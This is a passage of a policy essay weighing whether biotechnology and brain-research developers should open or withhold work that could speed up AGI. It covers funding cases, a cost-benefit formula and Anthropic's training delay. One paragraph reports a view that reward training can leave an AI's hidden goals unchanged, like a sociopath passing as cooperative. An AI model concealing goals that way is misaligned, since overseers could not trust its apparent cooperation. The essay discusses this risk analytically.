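Investors don't seem to have minded the release. Profluent announced in November 2025 that it had raised another $106 million, bringing its total to $150 million. According to the jobs site Simplify, it reached an agreement with the drug company Eli Lilly in April 2026 worth up to $2.25 billion plus royalties, though much of the money in such agreements usually depends on treatments that may never work. Other companies can profit from the free editor without sharing the proceeds. Parsers VC's *AI-first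 protein design* lists a January 2026 announcement from REPROCELL, which sells gene-editing services and cell lines that use OpenCRISPR-1.

The other company, Boltz, began with free software. In 2024 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, an AI model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, but limited it to academic research. Ouyang explains in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that MIT researchers responded by building an equivalent that companies could use too. Scientists downloaded the Boltz models more than five million times, and Pfizer scientists were among the first to try them.

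The researchers then founded a company, Boltz, which raised $28 million and announced a partnership with Pfizer in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Boltz Bags $28M Funding and Pfizer Partnership for Biomolecular AI Boost*. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Boltz and Pfizer Announce Strategic Collaboration* describes a platform that combines the free models with private software, an easier interface and the computing power to run them. Boltz has since developed newer models that it does not give away, and it charges customers according to use. Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026) reports that six of the world's twenty largest drug companies now pay for the platform, and that paid use has grown fiftyfold since June. Boltz does not disclose its revenue, which could still be small if paid use started from a very low level.

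Both companies show that a developer can give away something valuable and still raise money. But each kept back what it expected to sell next, so their examples don't show that openness is free. And no one can know how much they would have raised if they had released nothing.

### The closed alternative

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, chose to keep its technology secret. In February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, an AI system that predicts, among other things, how strongly a possible drug will bind to a protein. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that IsoDDE outperformed the free Boltz-2 model in the company's own tests, and that the company has no plans to reveal how it works. Its 27-page technical report gives the results but very little of the method.

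This gets around Arrow's paradox, because customers can judge what the system does without learning how to build one. It seems to have worked commercially. Isomorphic Labs has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds. In May 2026 it announced $2.1 billion in new funding, about twenty times what Boltz raised in November, and Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, puts its total for the year at $5 billion. It is hard to say how much of this is due to secrecy, because Isomorphic also has Google's backing and a connection to AlphaFold's Nobel Prize.

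A neuroscience laboratory could copy the approach by showing an AI company how much a learning rule improves training while keeping the rule private. Once the company had paid to see the rule, the laboratory would have to rely on a contract.

Gabriele Corso, who leads the competing developer Boltz, called Isomorphic's results "a new baseline to match — but also to pass", and thought that developers could still improve a lot using public data. The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 had already prompted the MIT group to build the model that became Boltz. So a developer who keeps a popular tool closed may prompt others to build an open competitor that takes some of its customers, and secrecy may not preserve all of its income.

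### Standards, staff and grants

Openness can also bring in help. Profluent asks OpenCRISPR-1's users to report what they find so that it can improve the editor. In July 2025, the company said that tens of thousands of researchers had accessed the sequence. Even if only a few of them report problems, Profluent learns things it would otherwise have had to pay to discover. A tool that many laboratories use may also become a standard that other people write software for and train students to use. The original developer then knows the standard better than anyone and is an obvious choice for paid work.

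Openness may also make hiring easier. Scientists build their careers on published work, and Arrow noted that prestige can partly replace money as a reward. A company that lets its researchers publish might therefore recruit some who would turn down a secretive one. This benefit is plausible but hard to value, and Isomorphic appears to have no trouble finding talented staff.

These benefits depend on users needing something more from the developer. A hospital with a free gene editor may want a better version for one disease, and a laboratory with a free mapping protocol may prefer to pay somebody else to run it. But an AI company that reads about a learning rule already has the chips and engineers to use it, so it has little reason to go back to the developer. Giving away a learning rule would therefore earn its developer less than giving away a laboratory tool. The rule would also be harder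 to sell, because a patent would be difficult to enforce and a secret might not last. By publishing, the developer loses the money it could have collected for the rule, which may be far less than the rule is worth to AI companies.

Grants avoid much of the problem by paying for the research in advance. Arrow concluded that society would get enough research only if governments, or other bodies that don't need to make a profit, financed it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviews several serious objections to this view and still finds that markets alone would put too little into new knowledge. Payne presents E11 Bio's philanthropic funding as the reason it can offer its methods openly. A developer funded this way has no research costs to recover, but it gives up income that could have paid for the next stage and has to go back to its donors instead.

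Those donors have their own views about AI. The summary of a 2024 Wellcome grant, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, includes the question "Could we make better AI by learning from brains?" and presents a positive answer as a benefit. A laboratory that wanted to withhold a mapping method because it might speed up AI would probably need a different kind of funder, one willing to pay for work that few people would ever see.

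## What brain and gene technology developers have chosen

Some of the largest recent funders of brain research, by contrast, are paying neuroscientists to find out how the brain learns so that engineers can use the answer to build more capable AI. Flourish, a New York company, raised $500 million for this in 2026 and plans to sell the results. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, has committed more than $1 billion over ten years and promises to give the results away.

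### Flourish and Astera

In December 2025 Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, pitched Flourish to Jeff Bezos with a press release for a product that did not exist yet, according to Wired's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain’s ‘Core Algorithm’* (2026). He proposed that Flourish would solve the two hardest problems in AI, power efficiency and continuous learning, by building a system that matched the human brain's computing capacity, learning efficiency and power use. Bezos invested $50 million and later almost doubled that amount. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the funding round valued the company at $2.5 billion, and the other investors included GV, the investment arm of Google's parent company.

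The other founder, the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, thinks today's language models need far too much electricity and text, and objects that they stop learning once training ends. He wants an artificial brain that runs on 50 watts or less, which is less than a tenth of the power used by one chip in an AI training cluster. By the end of March he had hired about two dozen neuroscientists and AI researchers, and the company was waiting for its electron microscopes. The team is focusing on cortical columns, small groups of neurons that repeat across the cortex and that one of its scientists calls the brain's "canonical computational unit."

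Flourish intends to turn what it learns into algorithms for existing chips rather than into new hardware, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. This is close to the outcome that worries Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen. Byrnes hopes scientists will understand the brain's motives before they understand how the cortex learns, but Flourish is starting with the cortex.

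Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, by mid-2031. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and even odds of arriving by 2030, there is about a 46% chance that it won't have arrived by mid-2031. With even odds by 2040 instead, that chance rises to about 80%. So if Flourish succeeds on schedule, its breakthrough could well come in time to matter.

Flourish has said more about its commercial plans than about what it will publish. It hopes to run a continually learning model on consumer devices, is reportedly talking to a chipmaker about a processor for it, and is developing a memory system that would reduce the data needed for training. Its investors have the usual reasons to want exclusivity, but those reasons don't determine what it will let its scientists publish, since Boltz and Profluent both raised money while giving away a good deal of their work.

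Ideas can also leave a company without publication. Greg Wayne leads Google's AI assistant project at DeepMind and also spends a fifth of his time at Flourish. His contract may well restrict what he can share, but he will still remember what he learned at one company while working at the other.

In December 2025, Astera promised more than $600 million over a decade to a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, known for work on how the brain recognises faces and objects (Astera, 2025). Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, its co-founder McCaleb (2026) promised more than $1 billion over the coming decade for brain-inspired AGI. It isn't clear whether the $1 billion includes the $600 million.

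Tsao's group suspects that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a speaker builds sentences from words and grammar. They plan to record large numbers of neurons, work out the code, and test it by writing patterns into a brain to produce particular perceptions. If that works, it might one day give blind people vivid sight. The findings will also go to Astera's AI division under Dileep George, who came from Google DeepMind. His researchers want to know how an agent can keep learning in a changing world, work out which of its actions earned a reward, and organise its memory. Nearly all of this is about what Byrnes calls learning, not steering, though one of the many questions in Tsao's programme is how the self acquires motivations.

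In *Understanding and engineering consciousness*, Astera commits to sharing its results, data, code, methods and technology as it produces them, and says it will be "delighted if others take our ideas and build on them." It expects this to help it reach its goals faster. McCaleb likewise argues that AGI will progress better if many groups work on it than if insights are kept private. The neuroscience group will publish only outside traditional journals, partly for speed, and is looking for ways to make its output more suitable for AI-driven discovery.

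Most arguments for openness are about fairness, power or catching mistakes. Astera's main argument is that openness speeds up progress, which anyone who wants AGI to come later will count as a reason not to publish.

Astera regards safety as a problem. McCaleb writes that nobody yet knows how to keep an AI's goals aligned with human values in situations its training did not cover, and he hopes that systems based on the brain will be more naturally aligned with how people think and perceive. Such systems might be easier for people to understand, but they could perceive and reason as people do without caring about people, because on Byrnes's account caring depends on separate circuits.

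If Flourish found a learning rule and kept it private, other AI companies would have to wait for a leak or work it out for themselves. If Astera found the same rule and published it, every AI company could use it at once, but alignment researchers and regulators would also know about it, and no single company would control it. In both cases somebody would immediately start building more capable AI from the rule, because that is why the project exists. A nonprofit doesn't need to earn money from a discovery, but its founders can want AI developers to use it as much as an investor does, so neither funding model prevents the result Benson-Tilsen fears.

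It is hard to say how much sooner this funding might bring AGI. At the estimated rate of about 0.8 days per $100 million of emulation funding, Flourish's $500 million would bring AI forward by about four days and Astera's $1 billion by about eight. But that estimate was for an average project, and Flourish and Astera employ engineers to turn neuroscience into AI, so a success could have a much larger effect.

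They may also find nothing useful. Ben Recht, a computer scientist who advises Flourish, recalls that researchers were keen on brain-like software decades ago, before language models took over. George has worked on such ideas for years, and his software at the company Vicarious attracted worldwide attention when it broke CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, after training on few examples. That was a real achievement, but today's leading models are based on the transformer instead.

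### E11 Bio's open maps

E11 Bio wants its maps to help with both AI and AI safety. When Payne announced PRISM in 2024, he listed AI first among the possible benefits of a mouse connectome. According to the announcement, the map could reveal blueprints for powerful AI that learns continually and uses little energy, and could also make AI safer. A year later, Flourish promised Bezos the same two things, continual learning and low energy use. Payne also invited partners who wanted to use the maps for more human-like AI, so E11 Bio must have known that AI developers might use them.

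Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, James Fickel, the Hearst Foundations and the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation as E11 Bio's philanthropic funders. Convergent Research sets up focused research organisations, which are temporary nonprofits that run like start-ups and pursue specific scientific goals. According to Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026), such an organisation typically starts with $50–100 million and has five to seven years to finish. The newsletter describes E11 Bio's work as too ambitious for academia but a poor fit for a company on that timescale.

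So E11 Bio probably gives up less by publishing than a company would. Payne says he favors openness because it gets the most out of the donors' money. Marblestone and Payne add that private firms are unlikely to pay for an open brain map, because no drug or biotechnology company could capture most of the benefit.

Marblestone and Payne's 2025 proposal also gives the fullest version of E11 Bio's argument about AI safety. Developers train AI partly with reward signals, such as people's ratings of its answers. This can improve a system's behaviour but seems to leave its hidden goals unchanged, and Marblestone and Payne compare the result to a sociopath who can pass as cooperative. Mammals have several, sometimes competing, reward signals from circuits deep in the brain that encourage bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has mapped all of these circuits in any mammal, and the existing cubic-millimetre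 maps of cortex leave them out. Marblestone and Payne think a map of them could serve as a reference design for AI with better motives.

The proposed project would cost $150 million over five years, about a third of it for equipment. It would map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in unusually cooperative colonies). Comparing them should show which circuits they share and keep researchers from generalizing too much from one animal.

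The planned order of work is awkward for a project about safety. The team would complete the connectome of a male mouse in the second year but would not concentrate on labelling reward circuits until the third. In the fourth year, it would invite alignment researchers to search the maps for useful circuits. This order hardly matters if Byrnes is right that a map of the cortex reveals little about how the brain learns. Otherwise, AI developers might have the cortex map for a year before anyone had labelled the circuits that are supposed to make AI better behaved. The project might be able to reduce this risk by mapping and publishing the deep structures first, without keeping anything secret permanently.

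E11 Bio has little control over who uses the data and software it has released. Anyone can download the PRISM images from Amazon's cloud without an account, according to E11 Bio's *E11bio PRISM*. E11 Bio had already published Volara, an open-source program for processing large microscope datasets, in May 2025. The licence terms still apply, but E11 Bio would have to notice a breach before it could enforce them.

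### From a nonprofit to Merge Labs

A nonprofit's early work can also lead to a company. In 2023 Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest Neurotech, another focused research organisation, to build tools for imaging the whole brain with ultrasound. It licensed technology from the company Butterfly Network, won a British government grant for clinical testing, and had implants ready for people in under three years. According to Neurotech Futures, Forest's team then helped found Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million in funding at a valuation of $850 million. Forest still exists and will work with Merge Labs.

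Merge's co-founders include Norman, Aflalo and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* lists OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell among the investors. Merge is developing brain-computer interfaces that would carry much more information than today's. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents these interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and says OpenAI will work with Merge on AI models for science. OpenAI did not mention whether Merge would publish its methods.

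In a 2017 post quoted by Mother Jones (2026), Altman gave a more anxious reason for such work. He predicted that people would build things smarter than themselves and then either fade away or "figure out what a successful merge looks like."

Merge is much less likely than Flourish to speed up AI by discovering how the brain learns, because that is not its main goal. A good interface would make AI more useful to customers, which would bring AI companies more revenue to spend on research. AI developers might also eventually learn something about thought from very detailed brain recordings from many people, but that is speculative. For now, Merge matters more as a warning that donors who fund a nonprofit's early research cannot assume that a nonprofit will do the rest, or that the next stage will be open.

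Convergent Research was pleased with the outcome and saw Merge's funding as proof that a small philanthropic project can attract enough private investment to go further. That is a fair point if the aim is to get a treatment to patients, since clinical trials are expensive. It is less reassuring to someone who chose a nonprofit to keep a technology away from AI companies.

### Companies that want more intelligent children

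In a 2023 essay, Bootstrap Bio founders Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan argued that very few people are clever enough to protect the world from a dangerous AGI, and that everybody's life may depend on a few hundred engineers and mathematicians. They hoped that gene editing could produce more such people. The founders first considered editing adults, then moved to embryos (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025, *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push*).

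Denecke has since told Mother Jones that the company closed for lack of money, but this doesn't show that investors rejected its argument about AI. The United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia all prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and many scientists consider the technique unproven and possibly dangerous. American law also bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, so companies in the field depend on private investors.

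Other companies have raised money for less ambitious aims. Preventive, which wants to edit embryos to prevent disease, launched in 2025 with $30 million from backers including Altman, his husband and Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics has the same aim and has not disclosed its investors. Nucleus screens embryos instead of editing them, and predicts IQ and hundreds of health conditions for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, traces the idea to a cousin who died in her sleep at 15, probably from an inherited heart condition.

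Several of the field's best-known investors, including Altman, Armstrong, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, also have large investments in AI. They may sincerely believe the world needs both. But Benson-Tilsen hopes amplified people will restrain dangerous AI, and some potential funders of amplification would lose money if that happened.

Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaire investors from taking over the technology of a well-meaning embryo-editing company. He conceded that he did not have a great answer. Releasing the technology openly would help prevent this, but it would also make investors harder to attract, and Bootstrap Bio already had trouble finding them.

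### A worried funder that asks for openness

Some philanthropists will pay for human enhancement because they worry about AI. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants on behalf of donors, held a special round for human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million from Jaan Tallinn. The fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* warns that AI could replace the human species entirely if people are not careful, and presents enhancement, especially of intelligence, as a way for people to keep pace. Grant recommendations were due by the end of November.

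By default, the fund requires grantees to release all the intellectual property openly. The licences it specifies let anyone reuse written work with credit, and let anyone, including an AI company, use and sell the software. The fund allows exceptions, such as for a component that reveals tampering, which might stop working if people knew its design. An applicant could presumably ask for an exception because a discovery might speed up AI, but the fund doesn't list that as a reason.

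The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application* asks how applicants will distribute an enhancement fairly, and suggests consulting disability advocates or setting quotas for particular communities. It has no questions about publication or how AI developers might use the results. The fund may raise these subjects in the general form that applicants also fill in, or in conversation.

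It is also unclear how strictly anyone enforces the default. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says in its general guidance that it only recommends grants, which other bodies pay, and does not usually follow what grantees do afterwards. Under the same guidance, though, companies outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia may have to accept stricter open-source commitments to satisfy American rules on how charities spend their money.

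Openness by default makes good sense for genetics. A better way to edit embryos would not help an AI developer, and openness makes it harder for one company or country to keep the technology to itself. The default makes less sense for research on how the brain thinks, which the grant round could also support. A grantee who found a learning rule useful to AI developers would have to publish it or negotiate an exception, even though the donor was worried about AI.

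The fund can avoid much of this problem by choosing its projects carefully. Benson-Tilsen, one of several people who recommended grants in the enhancement round but didn't have the final say, wrote beforehand that someone would have to change his mind about the dangers of brain emulation before he would want to support it. Turning down a project is much simpler than funding it and then trying to keep its results secret, although the applicant may find the money elsewhere.

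The default could also deter companies. One founder expected to need $20–40 million for a brain-editing therapy, and the whole enhancement round would cover at most a fifth of that. A start-up that accepted a share of the round would have to give away the rights it might need to attract the rest of the money.

### No known case of holding back

| | Who pays | What they publish | Is faster AI a goal or a worry? | Stated reason for openness or secrecy |
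|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | Investors ($500 million) | Unclear; plans to sell models | A goal | Unclear |
| Astera | The institute itself (over $1 billion in ten years) | Promises everything, including code and data | A goal, with hopes for safety | Many groups sharing ideas make faster progress |
| E11 Bio | Philanthropists | Data, software, protocols and DNA, on different terms | A goal, with hopes for safety | Gets the most out of donors' money |
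| Merge Labs | Investors, including OpenAI ($252 million) | Unclear | Wants people to interact with AI more easily | Unclear |
| Bootstrap Bio (closed) | Private investors | Unclear | A worry | Unclear |
| Enhancement grantees | Jaan Tallinn ($2–4 million in all) | Everything, by default | A worry for the funder | Partly legal, for some foreign companies |

No developer is publicly known to have withheld a biotechnology because it might speed up AI and said what they gave up by doing so. Herasight has not revealed how it built its intelligence score, and Boltz charges for its newest models. But both companies sell what they withhold, so their secrecy is not evidence of whether they worry about AI. The closest example comes from outside biology. Benson-Tilsen has admitted that he probably should not have published some of his work in mathematical logic.

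Scientists could have held back results without telling anyone, so the lack of a known case doesn't prove that nobody has. Still, people who plan large brain-mapping projects don't seem to treat faster AI as a danger. Moritz Helmstaedter, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, recently proposed mapping a whole human brain within a decade for $10–20 billion. According to the newsletter Neurotech Futures, the proposal calls for a broad ethical discussion first, mainly about how to obtain donated brain tissue. The newsletter lists insights for building better AI among the possible benefits.

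A developer who wanted to withhold a technology would have to estimate the lost income without figures from anyone else who had done so. A developer who had already withheld one could help by publishing how much income they gave up and describing the technology only in general terms. Even that would carry some risk, because a large enough figure would encourage others to look for the same technology.

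## Weighing faster AI against public benefit and lost revenue

A developer has to guess how much income an open release would cost and how much sooner it would bring dangerous AI, even without anyone else's figures to go by. Putting the guesses into a formula makes it easier to see which ones matter. The formula below is a simple illustration, and the example numbers are invented.

Suppose the technology already works, and the developer is deciding whether to open it or keep it closed. Opening it is the better choice if

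*w* × (*B* − *h* × (*Ao* − *Ac*)) > *L*

*B* is the extra public benefit of openness, such as cheaper research and treatments that nobody would otherwise have developed. *h* is the harm from bringing AI forward by one month. *Ao* is the expected AI acceleration, in months, if the developer opens the technology, and *Ac* is the expected acceleration if it doesn't. *L* is the commercial loss. *w* is how much the developer values a dollar of benefit to other people relative to a dollar of its own, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning equally.

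*Ao* is the product of three guesses: the chance that AI developers can use the release, the months it would save them if they can, and the share of those months they would not have saved without it. The first depends partly on how soon AGI arrives, and the third partly on how soon somebody else would have made the same discovery. Benson-Tilsen's warning to unusually insightful scientists is relevant to the third, because if they attempt something few others believe in and get surprisingly far, nobody else was about to produce the same result.

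Openly releasing a hypothetical method would be worth $300 million to the public and cost its developer $100 million. There is a 10% chance that AI developers could use the method. If they can, it would save them a month, and 30% of that saving would not have happened otherwise. *Ao* is then 0.1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.03 months, or about 22 hours. The table gives the results in millions of dollars. The developer opens the technology if the figure in its column is above 100.

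| Harm per month of acceleration | Acceleration if closed | Net public benefit of opening | Developer with *w* = 1 | Developer with *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 300 − 60 = 240 | 240: opens | 72: stays closed |
| 20,000 | 0 | 300 − 600 = −300 | −300: stays closed | −90: stays closed |
| 20,000 | 0.025 months | 300 − 100 = 200 | 200: opens | 60: stays closed |

If a month of acceleration does $2 billion of harm, the developer with a weight of 0.3 keeps the technology closed. It would do the same if faster AI did no harm at all, because it values the public benefit at $90 million, which is less than the revenue it would lose.

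If the harm from faster AI is valued at $20 billion a month, it is twice the public benefit of open-sourcing the technology. That harm alone is enough reason for even a charity with no revenue to lose to keep the technology closed.

The bottom row has the same harm per month, but the developer sells its closed technology to AI laboratories. The laboratories learn most of what they would have learned from a free release, so AI arrives 0.025 months sooner even if the technology stays closed. Opening it to everyone then brings AI forward by only about four more hours, and the public gets its $300 million. Closing a technology reduces the risk from AI only if AI developers can't get it, and they may be the customers with the most money.

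### When safety and profit favour the same choice

Revenue and AI risk are usually both reasons to keep a technology closed, so a developer that mainly wants the revenue can say it is worried about AI. In the example, the developer with a weight of 0.3 could truthfully announce that an open release would do $60 million of harm by speeding up AI, while leaving out that it had never intended to open the technology. Its managers might not notice the omission, since people easily believe that the profitable choice is also the responsible one.

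A good test of the developer's concern about faster AI is whether it refuses to sell to AI laboratories. At $20 billion of harm per month of acceleration, supplying them does 0.025 × $20 billion = $500 million of harm. A developer that believes this and gives other people's interests a weight of 1 should turn down any offer below $500 million, and one that gives them a weight of 0.3 should turn down any offer below $150 million. A developer that accepts $20 million either doesn't believe its own warning or gives other people's interests a weight of less than 0.04.

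The test works only if a company would lose something by refusing. For example, a company that screens embryos could promise never to supply an AI laboratory without losing any sales. The promise would also have to cover indirect access, because an AI company could get the same technology through a partner, or by investing in the developer or buying it. Flourish could not pass the test, because its business is turning brain research into AI.

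A developer's other secrets can also help reveal its motive. A laboratory worried about AI has no reason to withhold a better way of staining tissue that AI developers couldn't use. If it withholds that too, it is probably protecting its income.

Sometimes opening a technology raises revenue, as when free software attracts customers for a paid service. *L* is then negative, and safety is the only reason left to stay closed. Suppose opening would earn the developer an extra $20 million, and the harm is $20 billion a month with no sales to AI laboratories. A developer with a weight of 0.05 counts the $300 million net harm to the public as $15 million, which is less than the $20 million it would earn, so it opens the technology. This developer may be more worrying than one that exaggerates its concern about AI to protect its revenue, because the second at least keeps the technology closed.

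### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI companies also have trouble convincing people that their caution is sincere. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. In November Amodei added that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives but thinks they also apply to Amodei, whose moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics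 aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa on Anthropic's proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI: "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down."

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

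Delaying one Anthropic training run by six weeks would probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress. Its model's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, about 6% of the delay, because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Likewise, a biotechnology developer could wrongly assume that a method that saves one AI company a month on one project brings AGI forward by a month.

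The 22 hours of acceleration in the example would therefore cancel roughly a third to a half of what Anthropic's delay achieved. That is a tiny change in the date of AGI, but it is not negligible compared with one of the more costly precautions a leading AI company has announced.

Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. This commitment sounds smaller than the previous one but could have a larger effect. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider, Lifland estimates a delay of about two months for the first milestone and three and a half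 to five months for the second. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

A waiting period has more effect because it delays every new model, including the AI that does the research. A discovery about the brain could speed up AI in a similar way if it made AI systems better at research. The time it saved would then grow with each generation of models, so a single figure for the months saved could mislead a developer.

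If we knew what the delay cost Anthropic, we would have rare evidence of how much a well-informed company will pay to slow AI down. If it gave up, say, $500 million in profit for a delay of two and a half days, it paid $200 million a day, or about $6 billion a month. That figure would still overestimate *h*, because Anthropic also gained better security and a better-aligned model.

Investors don't seem to have expected a heavy loss. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after a stock market launch that raised $81 billion. They may have risen for another reason. The article also cites a recent estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

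A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether the delay was for show, since Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining several models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that employees would probably expose such a blatant deception. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as a natural break in the schedule.

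Outsiders have the same problem with a biotechnology company, because they need to know what it would have done if it had not been worried about AI. Karpf's objection to Amodei's plan for independent monitors also applies here. Amodei compares the monitors to banking regulators, but Karpf says those regulators work only because the government can impose serious penalties. A developer's promise not to supply AI laboratories would be more convincing if somebody could take the developer to court for breaking it.

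### Whose loss it is

Much of the lost revenue is money that the technology's users save, as in the earlier example of the brain-mapping royalty. The public loses only if that money would have paid for something useful that nobody else will fund, such as a clinical trial.

A developer who counts its own lost revenue must therefore also count what its users save, or it will be biased towards staying closed. Suppose that $80 million of the $100 million loss reaches users as lower prices, and that this is part of the $300 million public benefit. If the harm is $6 billion a month, opening does 0.03 × $6,000 million = $180 million of harm, which leaves a net public benefit of $120 million. This exceeds the developer's $100 million loss, so at a weight of 1 it should open. If it left out the users' savings, it would calculate a net benefit of only $40 million and stay closed.

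If the users who stop paying are AI companies, they may spend the savings on capabilities research, which a developer worried about AI has little reason to count as a public benefit.

Lost revenue can also make the public benefit smaller than the developer expected. A large company can absorb a loss of $100 million, but a start-up might close, leaving nobody to correct errors in the technology or help people use it.

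Donors can sometimes align the developer's interests with the public's. If the harm is $2 billion a month, a grant of slightly more than $28 million would persuade the developer with a weight of 0.3 to open its technology, and the public would gain far more than the grant cost. If the harm is $20 billion a month, the donor would do better to pay the developer to turn AI laboratories away.

A developer could also stay closed and spend its income on making AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to think that money and computing power could matter more than small changes in timing. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and paying customers. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company continues at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety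 research, most of it early, lowers this to 51% without changing when any capability arrives. In another scenario, the same approach lowers the chance from 25% to 14%.

Gan describes these figures as conditional on judgments about risk, not as estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If they are even roughly right, though, a developer with money to spend on safety research, or some influence over an AI company, might reduce the danger far more by using that money or influence than by withholding a release that would speed up AI by 22 hours. But a developer can promise to spend future profits on safety without spending anything now, so the promise can also be an excuse for secrecy.

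### Not building it

Comparing open with closed assumes that somebody will build the technology. That can hide how bad both choices are. Suppose that the technology would bring the public $150 million of benefit even if it stayed closed, and that openness would add the other $300 million. At a harm of $20 billion a month, the choices compare as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Choice | Public benefit | Harm from faster AI | Developer's revenue | Total |
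|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build it, keep it closed, refuse AI laboratories | 150 | 0 | 100 | 250 |
| Build it, keep it closed, sell to AI laboratories | 150 | −500 | 100 | −250 |
| Build it and open it | 450 | −600 | 0 | −150 |

As before, open-sourcing the technology is better than selling it to AI laboratories but worse than never building it. The cost of development, which the table leaves out, is a further reason not to build it. If the developer can't keep the technology away from AI laboratories, or doesn't trust itself to refuse their money, it should work on something else.

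Amodei argues against this option for AI itself, because if careful people don't build AI, humanity either goes without the benefits or gets it from authoritarian powers. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company builds AI quickly, but only 60% when a competitor does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

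The argument is weaker for most of biology. Several companies are racing to build AGI, but perhaps only one or two groups are working on a particular way of mapping brains, so the work may take longer if one of them stops. Who develops the technology also matters less, because an AI company can use a published learning rule no matter how well-meaning its discoverer was. Based on the record of AI safety research, Benson-Tilsen is skeptical that good people should do dangerous research because bad people might do it anyway.

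Deciding not to build the technology is easiest before work begins, when the developer has spent nothing, patients have not begun to hope for a treatment, and there are no partial results to leak. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives another reason to decide early, because it argues that an emulation project that stops halfway has already done most of its damage.

A developer who starts a project can decide in advance what would make it stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but doesn't say what evidence would change its mind. A neuroscience laboratory could be more specific by agreeing with its funders to end a project if an early result improved the training of an ordinary AI model. They could also agree to have someone with no stake in the project run the test, because after five years' work the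 laboratory's own scientists would find it very hard to recognise their best result as a reason to stop.

If the technology isn't built, patients lose its benefit, which is at least $150 million in the example. In reality, their loss is easy to ignore because nobody can say who would have lived longer with a technology that doesn't exist.

### What a month is worth

The obvious objection is that nobody can measure *h*. People can't observe how history would have gone if AI had arrived a month later, and there is no market for delay.

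A developer only needs to know whether *h* is above or below a threshold, not its exact value. In the example, a developer with a weight of 1 that doesn't supply AI laboratories should open if *h* is below (300 − 100) / 0.03, which is about $6.7 billion a month. Even this is hard to judge because the possible values of *h* vary so widely.

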